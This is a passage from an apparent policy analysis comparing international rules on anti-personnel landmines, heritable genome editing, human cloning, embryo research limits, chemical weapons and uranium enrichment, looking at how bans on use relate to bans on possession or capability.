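Before the recent withdrawals, the convention had 166 parties, or 85 per cent of the world's countries, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Civilian Landmine Casualties Escalate* (2025). They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 31 have finished clearing their land. Ukraine is the main exception on stockpiles. It ratified the convention in 2005 and should have destroyed its stockpile within about four years, but *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reports that it still had some 4.3 million Soviet-era mines in late 2024.

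Recorded casualties fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, but have since risen. The 2026 *Landmine Monitor* counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British mine-clearance charity. This was 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020. About 84 per cent of the victims were civilians. Myanmar had the most casualties, with 1,891. In Syria the number rose by more than half, to 1,602, as people returned to mined land after the Assad government fell.

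These totals are a poor measure of the convention's success because they include casualties from unexploded shells and every other kind of mine. MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025) attributes 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties in 2024 to factory-made anti-personnel mines. That is about a quarter of the total, but three times as many as these mines caused in 2020. Improvised mines, mostly the work of armed groups that cannot join a treaty, caused another 2,077.

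Information about who lays mines is more useful. The 2026 report found new use by the forces of Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine. Of these, only Ukraine is a party, so nearly all the parties appear to be keeping the rule against use. But most parties have not fought a war in which they would have wanted to lay mines, so this does not show how many would have done so without the rule.

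### Five withdrawals and a suspension

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention. They said that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Under the treaty, withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Abramson calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

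The war in Ukraine gave them a military argument. In 2023 Russian forces held a fortified line more than 800 kilometres long, and ICDS says the line's dense minefields played a significant part in blunting Ukraine's counter-offensive. But this evidence concerns mines in general, and the convention has never restricted the anti-vehicle mines that stop tanks. At the parties' meeting in December 2025, some delegations rejected the idea that any military value could outweigh the harm anti-personnel mines do to civilians.

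The convention's exit clause probably also encouraged the five to leave when they did. A state that gives notice during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends, so the ban stays in force when armies most want mines. Ukraine therefore could not withdraw, and ICDS argues that its neighbours left while they still lawfully could. The rule gives a government that expects a war good reason to withdraw early, even if it is not yet sure that it wants mines.

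Ukraine instead notified the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention's operation. Its foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen the present circumstances when Ukraine signed and ratified. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a fundamental change of circumstances can justify suspension only if it radically transforms a state's obligations. ICDS finds the argument hard to sustain, because the purpose of the landmine convention is to restrain armies in wartime. The other parties also rejected it, stating in the final report of their December meeting that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation".

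They were gentler about the withdrawals, expressing "regret" and calling them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this language was too weak. By November 2026, Poland and Finland were planning to make millions of anti-personnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Lebanon had joined in the meantime, leaving the convention with 162 parties.

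### What each agreement still restrains

The convention still has far more members than Amended Protocol II, which has 107. The convention's supporters attracted more members by giving up consensus and writing a strict rule without the largest military powers. The protocol's members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which agreed to it because they could shape the text and because it required so little of them.

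American policy shows how much the protocol permits. President Obama limited American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, and the first Trump administration lifted that limit for non-persistent mines in 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022, but in November 2024 he approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reversed Biden's policy. The Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* reports that he asked for a new policy within 90 days that would lift all geographic limits. Under his memo, regional commanders may decide where and when to use non-persistent mines. In the memo (Department of War, 2025), he also promises to keep complying with America's legal obligations on landmines. The United States can easily keep that promise because Amended Protocol II allows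 non-persistent mines anywhere, as long as they meet its technical standards and soldiers do not aim them at civilians or use them indiscriminately.

The five states that left the Ottawa Convention remain parties to the protocol. The mines that Poland and Finland plan to make must therefore be detectable. With narrow exceptions, their soldiers may lay these mines only behind guarded fences or if the mines have working self-destruct mechanisms.

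## Heritable genome editing: calls for a moratorium without a treaty

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo so that the resulting child carries the change and can pass it on. Most governments with a policy on the subject forbid it, but no worldwide treaty bans it, and states have never tried to negotiate one. Scientists and their professional bodies have instead called for moratoria, temporary halts that governments would observe voluntarily.

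### The same technique in research and reproduction

Gene editing became much easier after 2012, when scientists turned CRISPR, part of a bacterial defence against viruses, into an editing tool. Laboratories using earlier tools had to engineer a new protein for each stretch of DNA they wanted to cut, but with CRISPR they need only a new short piece of RNA to guide a standard cutting protein to the right place. The cell then repairs the cut, sometimes by copying a corrected sequence supplied by the scientists.

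Doctors already use CRISPR to treat sickle cell disease. These treatments edit somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction, so the patient's children should not inherit any mistake. To edit an embryo, a scientist can inject CRISPR into an egg along with the sperm. The embryo is ready for transfer to a uterus five or six days later. Until then, a researcher studying early development and a clinician hoping to make an edited baby may follow the same steps with the same equipment. Their work differs only when the clinician starts a pregnancy, which is the act most rules forbid.

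Editing embryos still often causes errors. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that CRISPR may cut DNA in the wrong place, or change only some of an embryo's cells, which is called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it cannot tell whether the rest have errors. Newer methods such as base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, cause fewer errors but have not solved mosaicism.

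Few couples need heritable editing. Those at risk of passing on a disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The number may be larger elsewhere, since there may be thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa who are certain to pass on sickle cell mutations. Most governments that forbid heritable editing therefore give up little today, much as governments gave up little by banning blinding lasers. They would give up more if editing could make children more intelligent, as some of its promoters hope, though many experts doubt that it will work for traits that so many genes influence.

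### The Oviedo Convention and national laws

The main binding treaty is the Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, a regional agreement usually called the Oviedo Convention. Article 13 permits a change to the human genome only if the aim "is not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". This rules out heritable editing even to prevent a fatal disease, and the rule has no expiry date. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* records that its bioethics committee reviewed the article after the arrival of CRISPR and decided against amending it. In 2022 the committee's successor clarified that nobody may use edited embryos for procreation, but that scientists may edit embryos for research with the approval of an ethics or regulatory body.

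By November 2025, 31 states had ratified the convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Six more, including Italy, Poland and Sweden, had signed but not ratified. Germany and the United Kingdom had done neither, Britain because it thought the convention too restrictive about embryo research, and Germany because many Germans thought it gave too little protection to people who cannot consent to medical research. States outside Europe may join, but none has, so the convention does not bind the United States, China or Japan.

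National rules reach much further. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) examined 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of these, 75 forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none explicitly allowed it. The countries were much less decided about editing embryos in the laboratory. The breakdown below comes from the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*.

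| Policy in the 96 countries | Starting a pregnancy | Laboratory research |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outright | 70 | 19 |
| Forbidden with exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| No policy, or an unclear one | 21 | 62 |

These figures support the hypothesis better than most evidence because they compare two rules about one technique across the same countries. More than three times as many countries forbade using the technique as forbade research on it. But most of the countries that did not forbid research had no policy on it, which does not mean they disagreed about it. The survey counted guidelines and professional codes as well as laws. A ban on research would also resemble a category ban more than a capability limit, so the figures do not show whether governments would accept a cap on how accurate or powerful editing tools may become.

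Two of the survey's four authors worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group that opposes heritable editing. One of them, Marcy Darnovsky, concluded that with so many countries in accord, a global agreement "could be within reach". But each country has so far kept the power to change its own rule.

### From the first summit to the first births

The argument over CRISPR and embryos began in early 2015, around the time of a Chinese experiment on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The Hastings Center describes two rival responses that March. Scientists working on somatic treatments published "Don't Edit the Human Germline" (the cells that pass DNA to the next generation) in *Nature*. A week later, a group convened by Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, proposed "a prudent path forward" in *Science*.

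In December 2015 the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit. Their statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), supported research on embryos but said that nobody should use edited embryos to start a pregnancy. It called clinical use "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that a proposed application was appropriate. It also called for the question to be revisited regularly. This was a conditional ban, whereas Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention forbids heritable editing however safe it becomes.

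In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. His team had tried to disable the CCR5 gene to make the girls resistant to HIV. Researchers around the world objected that this met no medical need and that the team had not properly explained the risks to participants. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, a Chinese court later revealed that a third edited child had been born. He Jiankui spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

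The announcement came just before a second summit, in Hong Kong. The summit's organizers considered clinical trials too risky but thought it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them (quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). Even at the height of the scandal, then, leading scientists did not want to rule out heritable editing permanently.

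### The dispute over a moratorium

In March 2019 Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Feng Zhang and 15 other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on using edited eggs, sperm or embryos to make children. BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* reports that they exempted laboratory research in which no embryo was transferred to a uterus. Some of the moratoria proposed for AI, by contrast, would stop development. The group suggested that governments declare that they would not allow clinical use for five years. They advised against a binding treaty, according to The Nature Institute, and wanted the international framework that followed to be voluntary as well.

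The US National Institutes of Health backed the proposal. Critics of the proposal mostly agreed that clinics should not yet edit embryos, but they did not want a moratorium. Sarah Norcross, who directs the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, doubted that a moratorium would have deterred He Jiankui, who had worked in secret and against a clear scientific consensus. This is a fair point about a determined individual, but the proposal was addressed to governments, which license fertility clinics and can prosecute doctors. It might have prompted some governments to close gaps in their laws.

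Doudna told the news site STAT that she preferred "strict regulation that precludes use" until scientists and the public had resolved the outstanding issues. In remarks reported by BioEdge, she said a moratorium was of indefinite length and offered no route to responsible use. The suggested five-year term partly addresses that objection, although temporary bans tend to outlast their terms. The legal scholar Kerry Macintosh shared that worry, arguing in *Heritable Genome Editing and the Downsides of a Global Moratorium* (2019) that a moratorium might encourage countries to ban the technique or postpone access indefinitely.

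The American academies and Britain's Royal Society replied in the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019) that they shared the group's concerns, but they offered a commission to define the criteria a proposed clinical trial would have to meet. Nearly everyone in the debate wanted the same rule for now, but they disagreed over whether governments should promise to keep it and whether to start planning for its end.

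The World Health Organization (WHO) had appointed its own committee of 18 experts after the births. In March 2019 it too called clinical use "irresponsible at this time" but did not endorse a moratorium. *WHO panel proposes new global registry for all CRISPR human experiments* (Cohen, 2019) reports that Margaret Hamburg, a co-chair, did not think "a vague moratorium" was the answer. In July the WHO's director-general accepted the committee's advice that regulators in every country should allow no further work of this kind until its implications "have been properly considered" (WHO, *Statement on governance and oversight of human genome editing*, 2019). This was very close to a call for a moratorium, but it included no end date or procedure by which states would commit themselves.

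The committee's final reports came out in July 2021 and proposed a governance framework, which WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021) summarizes. The framework lists twelve kinds of tools and institutions that governments could use, from legislation to professional self-regulation, and works through seven scenarios, including one about unscrupulous fertility clinics. The committee also recommended an international registry of research and ways to deal with illegal or unsafe experiments, but it did not write a rule for states to adopt. The Center for Genetics and Society's *WHO Asserts Leadership on Human Genome Editing* criticized the framework for dealing more with how to approach the questions than with how to answer them. That is accurate, but the committee's mandate was to advise on governance, and the WHO cannot impose laws on its members.

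### Companies and the position in late 2026

The organizers of a third summit, in London in 2023, said that scientists had still not established the safety and efficacy of heritable editing and that public debate had not concluded. In May 2025 three bodies that represent cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium. One was the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which has about 400 members, including biotechnology companies. Its *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) warned that acting too soon could damage the credibility of genomic medicine. The alliance's members therefore have a commercial reason to keep embryo editing separate from the somatic treatments they develop, though the technical objections are sound enough without that motive.

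The three bodies asked for stronger laws against clinical use and also wanted to restrict access to the equipment and materials needed for it. That goes beyond a use ban and would be hard to carry out, because laboratories need much of the same equipment for embryo research and somatic treatments. Patent licences already impose a narrower restriction. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing and a related method, told Undark that its licences forbid any use for human germline modification. The moratorium has no legal force, and BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* describes it as guidance for national legislatures.

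Some entrepreneurs had already decided to go ahead. NPR (2025) reported in August that Cathy Tie's new company was the first to announce publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. The company closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics, which said it would work only in the United States. A rival, Preventive, was reportedly considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the three gene therapy bodies responded to such plans by repeating their call and asking for "enforceable global governance", according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

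The American ban depends on a paragraph of about 100 words that Congress has attached to annual spending bills for roughly a decade. It bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering proposals for clinical studies with edited embryos. Congress could end the ban by leaving the paragraph out. Companies may also avoid national bans by working abroad, as fertility clinics have done with three-person IVF, which combines the parents' DNA with a small amount from a donor's egg. The United States prohibits the procedure, but a STAT investigation, summarized by the Center for Genetics and Society in November 2026, found that clinics in countries without regulation now offer it routinely.

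Meanwhile, permitted research has continued. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using base editing on human embryos not intended for pregnancy. The team found no large deletions and few small changes, but most of the edited embryos were mosaics. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that the work may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" limiting embryo editing in American academic laboratories. Neither the 2015 summit statement nor the 2019 call includes such an agreement, and both allowed research. Any informal restraint on the technique seems to have been weaker than the rule against pregnancies, and Chinese researchers had been using base editing in embryos since 2017.

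Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics was testing its technology on cells by late September 2026. The company hopes to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. If it succeeds, it will weaken the main argument for every moratorium proposed so far. A use ban justified by safety concerns lasts only as long as the danger, and the research it permits may remove that danger. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) predicts that countries' policies will diverge once heritable editing is safe and effective. Evidence of safety would have less effect on Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, which does not depend on safety.

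### The United Nations cloning talks, 2001 to 2005

Negotiations on human cloning show what could happen if states sought a treaty on embryos. To clone a person, a scientist would replace the nucleus of an egg with one from that person's body cell, grow an embryo and transfer it to a uterus. Researchers can create embryos in the same way and extract stem cells from them after a few days. As with gene editing, reproductive use differs from research only in the transfer to a uterus.

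In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on a treaty against reproductive cloning. No government defended the practice, but the United States, Costa Rica, Spain and others insisted that the treaty also forbid cloning for research. They objected to creating human embryos in order to destroy them, and argued that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would be unenforceable because someone could secretly implant an embryo made for research. Britain, Belgium, China and others wanted to protect the research. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter.

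The Assembly gave up on a treaty the following year and, in March 2005, adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. In it, the Assembly asked states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Supporters of a total ban could read this as covering every cloned embryo, while other governments could reply that research cloning was compatible with dignity. Britain voted against the declaration and said it would continue to allow research cloning.

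These talks partly support the hypothesis, since governments agreed about the use and disagreed about the technique. But they did not produce the use ban that everyone claimed to want. In the laser negotiations, states that hoped to ban production accepted a narrower protocol when they could not get their way. Many opponents of research cloning refused a similar compromise because they thought a treaty limited to reproductive cloning would amount to tacit approval of destroying embryos. Agreement on a use is therefore not enough for a treaty if a large group of states objects to what the treaty would leave lawful.

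The Council of Europe had avoided this dispute in its 1998 protocol, which bans creating a human being genetically identical to another but lets each country define "human being". When the Netherlands signed, it declared that it understood the term to mean only someone who had been born. By November 2025, 24 countries had ratified the protocol, but the Netherlands had not.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

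Many countries allow researchers to study a human embryo in the laboratory for up to 14 days after fertilization, or until the primitive streak appears, if that happens sooner. The streak is a band of cells that marks the start of the body's head-to-tail axis, and after it forms an embryo can no longer split into twins. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. By 2016 at least a dozen countries had adopted it in laws or guidelines, without any treaty.

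The rule shows that governments can agree on a technical threshold. It is easy to understand and applies whatever the purpose of the research. Strictly speaking, though, it is a use ban with a numerical threshold, because it limits how long a scientist may grow an embryo but not what the equipment can do. A laboratory may develop a method that could sustain embryos for a month, provided it stops each experiment in time.

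The 14-day limit also barely restricted scientists at first, because in the 1980s nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos growing for 12 or 13 days and ended their experiments because of the limit. Pressure to relax it soon followed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited activities, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator recommended extending the limit to 28 days.

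## Chemical weapons: from a ban on use to a ban on possession

Governments agreed in 1925 not to use chemical weapons in war, but for most of the century they could lawfully make and store as many as they wanted. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which they signed in 1993, also bans possession and requires its parties to destroy their stocks. Of the nine cases, this is the clearest example of a ban on use leading to a stricter ban. Even so, any country with a large chemical industry still has the ability to make the weapons.

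### The Geneva Protocol

The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, considered poison gas in 1920. Its military advisers thought gas cruel, but no crueller than some other weapons if armies used it only against soldiers. As Zanders recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), they also thought that limits on peacetime production would not stop anyone using gas in war, and they ruled out a ban on laboratory research. The French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture. He thought preventing manufacture would be even harder for gas than for guns, and many of the chemicals did have commercial uses.

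The victors of the First World War had already imposed a stricter rule on Germany. The Treaty of Versailles forbade it to possess, make or import chemical weapons, but the victors kept their own. In 1922 five naval powers agreed in Washington to ban the use of gas, but their treaty never entered into force because France objected to its provisions on submarines.

At a 1925 conference on the arms trade in Geneva, the United States proposed to ban exports of poison gas for use in war, which would have been a supply control. Countries without chemical industries objected that the exporters would still have gas of their own. The delegates then took up a French suggestion to ban use instead, and extended the ban to germ warfare at Poland's request, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

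The resulting Geneva Protocol forbids the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of bacteriological weapons, but it does not restrict making or storing them and provides no means of verification. The parties agree to be bound only "as between themselves", so Zanders reads the protocol as a contract. A state owed nothing to an enemy that had not joined, and it could reply with gas if another party used gas first. Many governments said this in reservations when they joined, so the protocol amounted to a promise not to use chemical weapons first.

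Only a state with its own gas could retaliate in kind, so the 1925 Geneva Protocol gave the least protection to states that had none. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties to the protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq began using it against Iran in the early 1980s, when Iran could not retaliate in kind. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States held large stocks of chemical weapons but did not use them against one another on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably explains this better than the protocol, which the United States did not ratify until 1975.

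### How the 1993 convention defines a chemical weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", so they may not use them even in retaliation. Most parties to the Geneva Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations.

Industry depends on many poisonous chemicals, so instead of banning them all, the negotiators made the ban depend on purpose. The convention, which the OPCW in The Hague carries out, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every such chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine,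 research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Armies may also use toxic chemicals for military purposes that do not depend on their toxicity, such as fueling rockets.

Under this test, a waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an army puts it in a bomb. The test also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

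The laser protocol also depends on purpose, since it bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind. But the convention adds a limit on quantity, which outsiders can measure. A defence laboratory could plausibly say it keeps a few grams of the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks, but not a warehouse full of it.

### What the thresholds do

Inspectors cannot tell what a chemical is for by looking at it, so the convention lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with few uses except as weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 contains other dangerous chemicals and weapon ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in bulk. The table gives the main yearly thresholds for a plant site, from the verification annex's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals*, *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals* and *Regime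 for Other Chemical Production Facilities*.

| Chemicals | Example | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, strictest group | BZ, an incapacitating drug | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | PFIB, a by-product of making Teflon | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
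| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Glyphosate, a weedkiller | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | Aspirin | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

These numbers determine who has to report a chemical and where inspectors may go, but they don't limit production. Whether a chemical is legal depends on its purpose. A company can legally make 50,000 tonnes of phosgene for plastics if its government declares the plant and admits inspectors. A government that makes one kilogram of phosgene to fill a shell breaks the convention, even though that amount is far below every threshold for phosgene.

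Schedule 1 is an exception. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, even for permitted purposes. It must make most of them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. These are limits on capability, and states from every region accepted them. But industry hardly needs these chemicals, so governments that had already decided to give up the weapons lost little by accepting the limits. The convention also required states to destroy or convert their chemical weapons factories, which reduced how quickly they could rearm but left the rest of their chemical industries intact.

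### Routine and challenge inspections

The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a Schedule 2 plant, and inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours. They compare the plant's records with its declaration, check that nobody has diverted chemicals to weapons, and take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. The OPCW selects Schedule 3 plants and plants making unscheduled chemicals for inspection at random, weighted by region and risk. It gives these plants 120 hours' notice, and inspectors normally stay no more than a day.

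Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so they would miss a secret factory. Any party may therefore demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The convention's ninth article, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, requires only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The inspected state cannot refuse, though it may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

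The convention allows the OPCW's Executive Council to stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 out of 41, vote to do so within 12 hours. The accuser and the accused may not take part in the decision. This prevents a single state from blocking an inspection of itself, as it could under a consensus rule. By 2021, however, no state had requested a challenge inspection. Governments may have worried about revealing their intelligence sources, or about giving the accused a propaganda victory if the inspectors found nothing.

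### The same test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had already combined a ban on possession with a test of purpose. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while a party to the convention, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

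In 1995 the parties began to negotiate a protocol that would have required declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies. In December the American delegation proposed to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year. The negotiations on the protocol never resumed.

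The American argument protected American interests, and many allies would have accepted an imperfect protocol, but the argument also rested on a real technical difficulty. An army generally needs tonnes of a chemical agent to affect a battle, so inspectors can use thresholds measured in kilograms and tonnes to identify which plants to inspect. Thresholds based on quantity would have been much less useful for biological weapons, because a laboratory can grow a small vial of bacteria into a large quantity within days, using equipment that also makes vaccines.

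The Biological Weapons Convention now has 189 parties, as Prior notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026), but still has no inspection body. A working group has been discussing verification again, along with six other subjects. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group had only five days of negotiation left after its August 2026 session before it was due to report to a review conference in 2027. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but still disagreed strongly about controls on transferring biological materials and technology.

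### Why states went further after 68 years

Chemical weapons had become less attractive to the largest armies. Gas masks and protective suits reduced their effect, wind could blow the gas back at the attacker, and nuclear weapons were a more powerful deterrent. In 1985 the US Congress ordered the destruction of the Army's ageing chemical stockpile. But the United States had not lost all interest in chemical weapons. The same law allowed a new generation of chemical shells, which the country began to produce in 1987.

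Iraq made the danger of letting countries possess chemical weapons much clearer. It used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops, and in 1988 it killed thousands of Kurds in a gas attack on the town of Halabja. The Geneva Protocol did not prohibit Iraq from producing these weapons and, as NTI notes, implicitly did not cover civil conflicts. Iraq also showed that a middle-sized country could build an arsenal with chemicals and equipment bought from foreign companies. The big powers, whose own troops might face such an arsenal, now had more reason to want a ban on possession.

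Those purchases embarrassed the chemical industry, which had reason to fear that governments would write strict rules without consulting it. Companies advised the negotiators, hosted trial inspections and won protection for commercial secrets. Later they also had a financial reason to support the convention. From 2000, its parties would be able to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another, so American companies stood to lose customers if the United States stayed out. They lobbied the Senate to approve ratification, which it did in April 1997, days before the convention entered into force.

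The end of the Cold War probably did most to determine when countries agreed to ban possession. Negotiators in Geneva had been stuck for years over inspections, which Moscow regarded as spying. In 1987 the Soviet government accepted challenge inspections in principle, and in 1990 the two superpowers agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped the American demand to keep a small reserve until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. The Conference on Disarmament finished the text in September 1992. The Conference worked by consensus then, as it does now, so the consensus rule alone does not prevent strict agreements when the largest military powers want them.

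### Destroyed stocks and later violations

The convention has 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. The parties declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), which was written for a student simulation of the OPCW. States finished destroying all declared stockpiles in July 2023, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023). The United States finished last, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. Weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War remain a separate problem. In November 2026, China complained that Japan had missed its deadlines for destroying them, as reported in Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

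These figures cover only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and by the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. But President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons, according to Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026). In 2020 OPCW investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that this was the first time the organization's staff had formally accused a party of using chemical weapons.

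After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let inspectors in. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). More than a decade of inspections under Assad had not accounted for these bombs. Koblentz warns that this work is at risk because the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

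The war in Ukraine has tested the rule on tear gas. The convention lets police use it against rioters but forbids armies to use it "as a method of warfare". In November 2024 the OPCW reported finding CS, a common tear gas, in samples from a Ukrainian trench. It did not determine who had used the gas, but Ukraine and its allies blame Russia, which denies it.

Western governments also hold Russia responsible for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. In 2021, 55 states issued a joint statement on the Navalny case, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Both men were poisoned with Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The schedules did not list these agents in 2018, but the general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use them as weapons. In 2019 the parties added Novichok agents to Schedule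 1 so that governments would have to declare them and submit to inspections. This was the first change to the schedules since the convention entered into force.

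## Limits on uranium enrichment

Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 regulates dangerous material mainly by its purpose. A country without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium to any level if it does so for peaceful purposes and lets inspectors account for the material. Governments have tried several times to set stricter rules for all countries, with little success. But in 2015 Iran agreed with six other countries to numerical limits on what its enrichment plants could do, and it kept to the main ones until 2019.

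### From natural uranium to weapons grade

Only 0.711 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in bombs and most reactors. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, according to Energy Education's *Separative work unit*, while weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent. To raise the share, engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so a plant links many of them in a cascade. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how many times the gas passes through them.

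The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, calls uranium low-enriched below 20 per cent and highly enriched at 20 per cent or above. The line has some basis in physics, because a bomb needs more uranium the less enriched it is, and below about 20 per cent the bomb would be too heavy to be practical. But nothing abrupt happens at 20 per cent, and civilian reactors have used fuel on both sides of the line. The Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes, ran on 90 per cent fuel when the United States supplied it in the 1960s, and Argentina later converted it to use 20 per cent fuel.

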